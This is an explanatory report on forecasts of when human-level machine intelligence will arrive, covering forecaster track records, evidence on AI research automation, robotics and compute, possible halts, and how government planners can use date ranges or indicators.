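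Forecasters in the contest also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

LEAP's forecasts have also been too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd's own median revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may have been too high.

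Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very rapid improvement in AI were right, but that predicting it will transform the world is a separate claim, and the growth and job losses have yet to appear.

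### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public last overall for the previous 18 months, because they underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Mostly, only company leaders overestimated it, and he thinks a simple correction to their forecasts would have worked well, since what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

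Todd's assessment sounds much kinder than AI Forecast Ledger's four misses out of five, which include predictions by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The Ledger counts anything after the deadline as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was. Neither method gives a reliable correction for a company leader's AGI forecast, since we can't infer from a delay of up to a year on a six-month promise how a promise about the next five years will turn out. One of Amodei's boldest predictions is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

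*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its creators to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured the speed of actual progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario, so 100% means exactly on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to 75% in July. According to Todd, it was between 70% and 90% by August.

The scenario was published in April 2025. Its final acceleration, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the acceleration would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end after about 51 months, in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo added about a year for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

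The scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on others:

- It expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.
- It had OpenAI reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, four months before the company did.
- It put the leading company's yearly revenue rate at $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- It expected $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

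Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, so they had some freedom in how to do it. Their published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the curve on that graph, but 104% as fast as the curve they say their model should have produced. They calculated the overall pace by averaging over categories, which gave about 65%, when averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. They also published their data.

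Lifland and colleagues correctly predicted that early personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users while coding agents spread quickly. They concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, but estimated that this had reversed by November 2026.

### Short timelines against long ones

Epoch AI compared the 2025 contest scores of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later, and found no clear difference in accuracy on the benchmark questions. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time. Benchmark accuracy in this contest therefore doesn't indicate which group is right about arrival dates.

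The people with shorter timelines predicted higher scores, but the difference over a single year was small. Two people can expect the same progress in 2025 and still disagree about 2040 if one expects the trend to stall or thinks that benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much a high benchmark score means.

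A forecasting question helps much in choosing between two theories of when AGI will arrive only if they lead to very different predictions about the answer. Suppose a FrontierMath score near 40% has a 50% chance under a theory that AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 40% chance under a theory that it will arrive after 2050. Someone who found the two theories equally plausible before seeing that score should afterwards favour the first by only 56% to 44%.

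The contest could not have tested the late dates, because nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040. Even the group with "long" timelines mostly expected it in the 2030s.

### From slow benchmark forecasts to late arrival dates

Most groups underestimated progress on benchmarks, so they may also be placing AGI too late. This inference is strongest when both errors have the same cause. Todd says he predicted too little progress partly because he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. On a test where progress is exponential at first, going from 2% to 4% takes as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone who made these mistakes and then used the same growth rate to forecast AGI would predict too late a date.

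Many researchers don't base their dates for HLMI on their forecasts for particular tasks. The two have moved independently, so correcting the task forecasts wouldn't help much in correcting the dates.

The definition of HLMI weakens the argument further. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master mathematics in 2035, office work in 2045 and plumbing in 2060. HLMI requires all three, so the forecaster expects it in 2060. If AI masters mathematics in 2026, nine years early, the date for HLMI stays at 2060 unless the same advance helps with plumbing. So far the largest surprises have been in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, while researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about robots. The argument is stronger for definitions of AGI that cover only desk work.

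The record also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate the pace of progress. A prediction that something will happen in 2054 can be proved wrong by 2026 only if it happens early. Predictions that will turn out too early can't yet be counted as errors. This affects the Millennium Prize question and the survey milestones, but not questions about a test score or a company's revenue on a fixed date, because those forecasts can prove too high or too low. On the fixed-date questions, LEAP and XPT forecasters still clearly underestimated progress, but the 2025 contestants were close on most benchmarks.

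A good short-term record also doesn't identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk by 2100. That comparison concerned risks rather than arrival dates, and only 38 questions had been resolved.

The misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a slowdown without giving a reason, and to move dates for desk-work AGI somewhat earlier, though they don't show by how many years. A more direct test comes in 2030, the deadline for the XPT's question about whether Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%.

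## What evidence favours each of the three ranges?

Past accuracy doesn't show whose long-range dates are right, so the choice between the ranges depends on what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Most of the good evidence concerns work done on a computer. People who expect HLMI before 2042 think AI will be able to do other work soon after it can do computer work. People who expect it later think the hard part is the other work, or inventing some method that doesn't exist yet.

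### The case for arrival before 2042

AI now does some intellectual work better than almost anyone. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result. Latent Space reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test whose best overall score was 41% at the end of 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

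People who expect early arrival care even more about the speed of progress. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models perform after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

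Although these steps look small, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics when this measure, also called the loss, reached about 0.76. METR calculated from the same data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could bring a similar run of discoveries to pretraining as soon as 2027.

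The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from later stages of training. METR therefore compared a fast year with an unusually slow period. The test data was also limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of the measurement.

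The other main argument for early arrival is that AI speeds up AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* sets out Tom Davidson's version. Perhaps a few dozen top researchers produce the biggest advances today. An AI as good as they are could run as thousands or millions of copies, each generation helping to design the next. In 2025, AI researchers interviewed in one study estimated that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the company had reached the bottom of that range by October 2026.

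A lasting doubling of the pace of progress would move many dates from the middle range into the early one, but only if every skill HLMI requires improves at the doubled pace.

### The case for 2042 to 2062

People who favour the middle range can accept nearly all of this. They expect AI to master most desk work fairly soon, but HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it requires AI to master *every* task, including physical work and the unusual tasks that each come up rarely but together make up much of many jobs.

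The gap in physical work is large. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes or washing dishes, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual review of AI.

Current models also fall short in office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing. His definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he notes leaves out most actual jobs.

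Growth in computing power has slowed as well. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of new AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

During 2026, the argument about desk work became much weaker, while the one about physical work changed less. The 2042 to 2062 range also requires a delay that lasts past 2042 but ends by 2062. Building millions of robots or reorganising companies could easily take 20 years, but that time doesn't count because HLMI depends on feasibility, not adoption. The delay has to come from the difficulty of the last few tasks or the cost of machines that can do them, and nobody has a good way to estimate either.

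### The case for after 2062, or never

In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Doubt about scaling was common at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines announcing the end of scaling, which the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm.

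If current methods are not enough, AGI will require new ones, and we can't predict when they will be discovered. Davidson's base rates put most of the probability after 2062 for this kind of reason. Shortages of money, electricity and data could also slow progress before anyone finds those methods. Governments could also ban the work, and if the ban lasted, HLMI would never arrive even though it was technically possible.

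The AAAI poll asked whether scaling would be enough, though, not when AGI would arrive. Someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI in 2035 from a new method. Data that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed in December 2026 show how much methods matter. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

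| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but was less capable than o1 and o3. Their lead came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The poll's respondents may therefore have been right about scaling in the narrow sense of scaling pretraining, though some may have counted reinforcement learning as a current approach.

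The case for a late arrival now depends on the stronger claim that the methods still missing are much harder to find than those of the past few years. The argument that pretraining had stopped improving no longer supports it. A deliberate halt has become a more serious possibility, because the heads of the leading companies have begun asking for a slowdown.

### Does research automation feed on itself?

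The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the next year.

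Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, and METR's own staff disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller effect. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the best models since late 2024. The comparison may understate the acceleration, since Epoch AI's period starts after reasoning models had already sped up progress. But OpenAI credits most of its 2026 gains in pretraining to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation.

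The two companies may use AI differently. METR may also have given AI too much of the credit at Anthropic, or OpenAI may have given it too little.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure AI's help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude, but warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the figure still implies coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

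Such self-reports can be badly wrong. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers thought the tools had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer when using them. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how much it helps them.

Even a true twelvefold gain could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of research twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. Overall speed is then:

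1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/12)

If *p* is 55%, research goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% infinitely fast, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. The feedback can become much stronger only if AI takes over the remaining 45%, which probably includes deciding what to try and judging whether it worked.

AI is making progress on parts of that work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. iXBT reports that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people, though some pretraining specialists said they had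 developed ideas with an agent.

AI agents have done worse at open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers took the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they spent less than half of their budget for AI use. The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging.

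The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test with a more objective score. Volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to reduce it further, and the best two cut it by about 1% and 1.5%. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% reduction, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. Both experiments came before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so newer models might do considerably better.

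OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If the pace of AI progress at a leading company has doubled again by then without faster growth in computing power, the early range becomes more likely. If AI does nearly all the coding and experiments but progress is still about twice as fast as before, the feedback from AI to AI research is probably weak.

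### Do skills carry over to whole jobs?

The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI models can't yet learn on the job. His evidence was that AI companies pay experts to create practice tasks for web browsers, spreadsheets and other common tools. A model that could learn as people do wouldn't need special training for each program. He also found it implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that had it. He nevertheless describes himself as "explosively bullish" about the more distant future.

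A good reply to part of this argument is that even a model that could learn to use spreadsheets at work might as well learn once, in training, so that every copy has the skill. Dwarkesh partly accepts this reply.

The 2026 results also weaken the claim that AI can't learn in unfamiliar situations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore a new environment and work out what to do there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the test's organisers as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with no public instructions into a game console, and it succeeded on the first attempt.

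But a job lasts for months and involves colleagues, changing goals and work that nobody grades automatically. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and the best one, Fable 5.2, averaged 82% against the standard for staff. That is close, but someone still has to find and fix what is missing. METR found in March that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic tests.

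Reliability matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, this would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. That is impressive for an assistant, but an accountant whose work nobody checks would need to be more reliable.

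Some gains may also depend on what developers chose to train for. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but not on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. That may be because developers have not focused on such conditions.

The most useful observation would be an agent that joins an unfamiliar organisation and becomes as good as an experienced employee within months, without its developer training it for that job. Testing agents on complete paid projects would also help. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that in October 2025 clients would have accepted only 2.5% of the freelance projects done by the best agent. Agents have improved greatly since then. If the models of 2029 pass every exam but still can't meet Epoch AI's staff standard, the later ranges become more plausible.

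### How fast will robotics follow?

Dwarkesh thinks robotics is mainly a software problem. People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for much useful work. If he is right, an AI that learns as easily as a person would solve most of robotics soon after it appeared.

Recent results support this view. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Fable 5.2 controls physical robots on tasks it was never specifically trained for, including solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, which simulates a two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Language models may therefore be starting to replace specialised robot software, as they replaced specialised translation programs.

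Still, simulations don't test robots on real objects, and a demonstration video shows what a robot can do but not how often it fails. The 12% figure for household tasks dates from April, before Fable 5.2, but it is a better guide to ordinary work than either.

Small errors also compound over a long task. If a household task has ten steps and a robot completes each one 81% of the time, it finishes the whole task 12% of the time. To finish 90% of tasks, it has to succeed at about 99% of steps, which means making roughly one-nineteenth as many errors. That could take two years or 20, depending on whether the remaining errors have a common cause or hundreds of separate ones.

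Price is another obstacle, because HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers. It also has to handle rare and dangerous work, where practice is expensive and mistakes can kill people.

The best evidence would be robots' success rates in unfamiliar homes and workplaces. If robots reached 90% on a wide range of tasks by the early 2030s, at a cost close to human wages, the main argument for the middle range would no longer hold. If they were still below 50% despite much better AI for office work, HLMI would look unlikely before 2042, though AGI limited to desk work would not.

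### Will growth in inputs continue?

So far, money has not run out. Lynch reports that companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130% more than in 2024. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, also grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

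Investment can't keep growing by 130% a year until 2042. Five more years at that rate would take it to about $37 trillion a year, more than the US economy now produces annually. Electricity supply is also limited, and AI data centres already have 29.6 gigawatts of capacity, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

A slowdown in inputs would affect the middle range most. If rapid growth in computing produces HLMI, it will probably do so within about ten years, while that growth lasts. Otherwise, progress may depend on slower research, and there would be no particular reason to expect HLMI by 2062.

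Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, IT之家 reports, so the company's progress did not require enormous training runs. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power, which suggests they find computing power harder to replace. Help Net Security says OpenAI expects that computing power could become a more important constraint as AI removes others.

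Data seems a weaker limit than it did in 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, so the limited supply of text had not stopped models from improving. Reinforcement learning also creates new training data when a computer can check the answers. The shortage of data is more serious where nobody can easily score the result, as in management or nursing.

If new chip capacity grew less than 1.5-fold a year and algorithms did not improve faster, that would favour the later ranges. This argument for delay would be much weaker if models kept improving at the 2026 pace while chip growth slowed.

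### Will governments stop it?

Until recently, most calls for a halt came from campaigners. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

Companies have also slowed some of their own work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI said in August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It also wants Congress to make leading companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic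 can verify the delay and that Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule.

A 90-day wait would hardly affect the bands. Even if it stopped all progress, the loss would be about six months of progress at the old pace, since Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast. To move HLMI from 2035 into the late band, a halt would have to last at least 27 years and hold in every country capable of the work.

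A long halt would also need a limit that inspectors could check. Pachocki proposes shared limits based partly on log-perplexity. Kaplan replies that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so a limit based on loss alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A limit of 10^26 training operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The participants also doubt that Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot would slow down.

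But support for a halt could grow quickly after a serious accident. Training the best models still takes large data centres and chips from very few manufacturers, which governments could control. Such controls will become less effective if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a capable model needs.

A binding agreement between the United States and China that limited training and let inspectors into data centres would be a good reason to move probability from the early band to the later ones. It would be a much better reason if it survived a change of leadership in either country. A US law that only required companies to wait 60 to 90 days between models should change almost nobody's choice of band.

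## How should a planner use date ranges?

In a scenario, the date band sets how much time institutions have to prepare. Counting from December 2026, they have at most 15 years in the early band, 15 to 35 in the middle band and more than 35 in the late band. A health ministry can use the early band to test whether it could cope with 15 years' notice or less, without predicting that HLMI will arrive by then. A scenario with a 10% chance of happening can still be worth planning for if it would do enough damage.

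LEAP's forecast gives the middle band only about a 31% chance, so it is not a safe assumption even though it lies between two extremes. The consequences of a wrong guess also depend on whether HLMI arrives earlier or later than expected. A government that prepares for 2050 will have no support ready for displaced workers if HLMI arrives in 2032. Preparing for 2032 when HLMI arrives in 2050 would mostly waste some money, unless the government had done something hard to reverse, such as closing medical schools.

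Another mistake is to treat 2042 as a deadline. LEAP's forecast implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 25% chance by 2042. A government that planned to be ready only by 2042 would therefore be late in about four-fifths of the cases in which AGI arrived by then.

### How bands age

"Within 20 years" now reaches to 2046 instead of 2042. A planner can keep the calendar years or keep the distances, and the choice changes how LEAP's forecast divides:

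| Choice | Early | Middle | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the years (2042 and 2062) | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| Keep the distances (2046 and 2066) | 33% | 28% | 39% |

Moving the boundaries adds eight percentage points to the early band, even though no forecaster has changed their mind. It also keeps the middle band always 20 years away, so preparing for it never becomes urgent. Fixed years avoid both problems, but the early band gets shorter every year, and planners will eventually have to replace it.

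Official scenario projects have used both fixed and moving end dates. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, prepared for a summit in November 2023, warned that parts of it might soon become dated. For the 2026 edition, the UK government kept 2030 as the target year and rewrote the evidence and all five scenarios. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* covers the next 36 months, so its end date should move with each revision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) promises updates throughout the year because "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision".

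Scenarios can become outdated within months. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, used evidence up to October 2025. It presents four futures as plausible, without giving probabilities, from a halt at roughly the October 2025 level of ability to AI that matches or surpasses people in most respects. By the end of 2026, AI had moved well past the level of that imagined halt, so progress could still stall, but only at a higher level.

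### What four years without HLMI tell us

Planners also have to update the probabilities, whichever boundaries they choose. The simplest update accounts for HLMI not having arrived yet, and it changes the probabilities only a little.

In AI Impacts' 2022 forecast, about 6% of the probability fell between the survey and the end of 2026, and 27% falls before 2042. Removing the 6% that did not happen and rescaling the rest gives:

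(27 − 6)/(100 − 6) = 22%

Non-arrival therefore lowers the chance of the early band by about five percentage points. It moves the median year from 2060 to about 2062.

Even modest evidence about what AI can do changes the probability more than four years of waiting does. Suppose a planner thinks the results of the past four years were twice as likely if HLMI arrives before 2042 as if it doesn't. The 22% then becomes 36%. Forecasts in AI Impacts' later surveys moved further in the same direction.

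### Scenarios that don't start from a date

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios but gives no date ranges for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, including reliable AI agents, a narrow American lead over China and a binding international safety agreement. Each factor could be true or false, which makes 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the scenarios with feedback from 20 experts.

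The team chose not to assign probabilities to the futures it selected, and its selection would be a poor basis for estimating them. For example, it left out futures in which powerful models are freely downloadable but not misused on a large scale. It considered these futures plausible but thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers.

This method has the advantage that many of its factors have measurable thresholds. For example, the automated research factor counts as true when AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is below that threshold.

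The scenarios also include expected scores on RE-Bench, a machine-learning test. The best score expected by the end of 2025 was no more than about 1 in Plateau, the slowest scenario, and 1.21 in Take-off, the fastest. The actual score was 1.13. This result was closer to the fast scenarios, but one test can't identify the right one.

In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest and progress levels off by late 2026. None of this has happened. Planners can still use the scenario to consider what a stall would mean, provided they move it to a later date.

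### When the effects come before the arrival

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how automation affects wages. Its model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises steadily as computing improves. If human work has a maximum complexity, the threshold eventually passes it and all work is automated.

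They simulate full automation within five years and within 20, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in May 2023. Counting from then, full automation would arrive by 2028 in one scenario and by 2043 in the other. In their other two scenarios, people always have some tasks that machines can't do. One continues past trends, with output growing about 2% a year. The other begins with a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, and then slows.

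In the model, workers earn more than the machines that could replace them only while labour is scarce. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks, labour remains scarce as long as the economy has more than

Φ/(1 − Φ)

units of capital for each unit of labour. The simulations start with 4.6 units. Without new investment, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks, because 0.82/0.18 is about 4.6. The remaining tasks would then be too few to occupy everyone, so some people would compete directly with machines and wages would fall to the machines' level. Investment raises the limit, so slower automation gives wages more protection.

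In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. In the scenario with a burst of automation, they also collapse but start growing again in about year nine.

Anyone who plans only around HLMI could be unprepared for that last scenario. Some tasks remain out of reach, so HLMI could arrive after 2062 or never, yet workers would face a crisis within a few years. That timing is probably too fast, because the model includes no delay between when automation becomes feasible and when it is adopted.

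### A ten-year training programme

Suppose a government is deciding in early 2027 whether to pay for ten years of training for tax accountants. A new group starts every year from 2027 to 2036 and qualifies after three years. Each group then has to work for nine years before its training pays for itself, which happens in 2039 for the first group and 2048 for the last.

Those are the years that matter for this decision, and neither is a band boundary. Accountancy is desk work, so LEAP's AGI forecast is a better guide than forecasts of HLMI. LEAP's forecast implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and about 36% by 2048. A programme for electricians would need a forecast that includes physical work.

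The table shows how AGI's arrival in each band would affect five possible steps:

| Step | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 | AGI in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach students to direct and check AI | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Review recruitment every year | Essential | Worth the small cost | Worth the small cost |
| Draft rules for income support and retraining | Needed during the programme | Useful, with revisions | Cheap, but probably out of date by then |
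| Commit to all ten groups now | Loses money on every group | Pays off | Pays off |
| Open a college in 2029 that takes 25 years to pay off | Loses money | Falls slightly short | Pays off |

The first three steps make sense whatever the date, though their value varies. Whether the other two make sense depends on the date. Even for those two, the government doesn't always need to distinguish all three bands, since the decision to fund ten groups is the same for 2050 and 2070.

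A break clause, which would let the government stop after any year, could make that decision easier. Suppose each group costs £20 million and the clause adds 3%. The clause would cost at most £6 million over the whole programme, and using it after five groups would save £100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of needing to stop that early is above 6%. People who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive might still agree that the chance is that high.

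Some accountants would still have work just after AGI arrives. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects some professionals to continue for a while as a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice because clients or the law require a person. But qualifications could lose value before AGI arrives. Korinek cites early evidence that AI helps less experienced workers more than experts, which reduces the advantage of expertise.

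In a ten-year regulatory programme, too, the value of some measures depends on the arrival date. Hiring technical staff and requiring companies to report incidents are useful in every band. Detailed licensing rules written around today's models are less useful if those models will soon be obsolete. An international inspection system may take a decade to negotiate, so a government that wants one in place before an early arrival has to start now.

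Some researchers would put most of the effort into preparing for early arrival. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a one-day exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because there may be little time. Convergence Analysis also wants planners to take short timelines seriously, and loosely defines "short" as up to about 15 years, which now covers the rest of the early band.

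This emphasis can go too far. When Britain's health department adapted the UK government's scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios that fit that assumption. That helped the department concentrate on how to use AI, but it can't use those scenarios to find out whether a plan would fail if progress slowed. The UK government also warns that slower progress could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later.

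### Watching indicators instead of dates

The government could avoid choosing a date by deciding in advance what it will do when certain things happen. Korinek suggests watching four kinds of evidence:

- research breakthroughs, especially those that automate research itself
- the performance of new AI products
- the use of AI across the economy
- financial markets, which reflect investors' expectations but are prone to booms and busts

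The government could stop recruiting for the accountancy programme once AI matches a qualified accountant on 90% of a sample of real tax cases. Unlike a fixed date, this rule doesn't need revising when forecasts change, and people who expect AGI in 2035 and people who expect it in 2070 can agree on the rule.

But an indicator helps only if it gives more warning than the response takes. New students need three years to qualify and nine more to break even, so protecting a group that has just started would require a warning 12 years before AI took over the work. On METR's trend since 2023, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to year-long ones in only about two and a half years. At that speed, the rule would save the cost of training later groups but do little for students already enrolled.

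Some indicators would also change too late to give useful warning. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages are still rising shortly before they collapse, so a ministry that watched only wages would see no reason to act. Tests of AI's abilities give earlier warning, but they can stop measuring progress once systems score near the maximum, and developers may keep their best evidence private.

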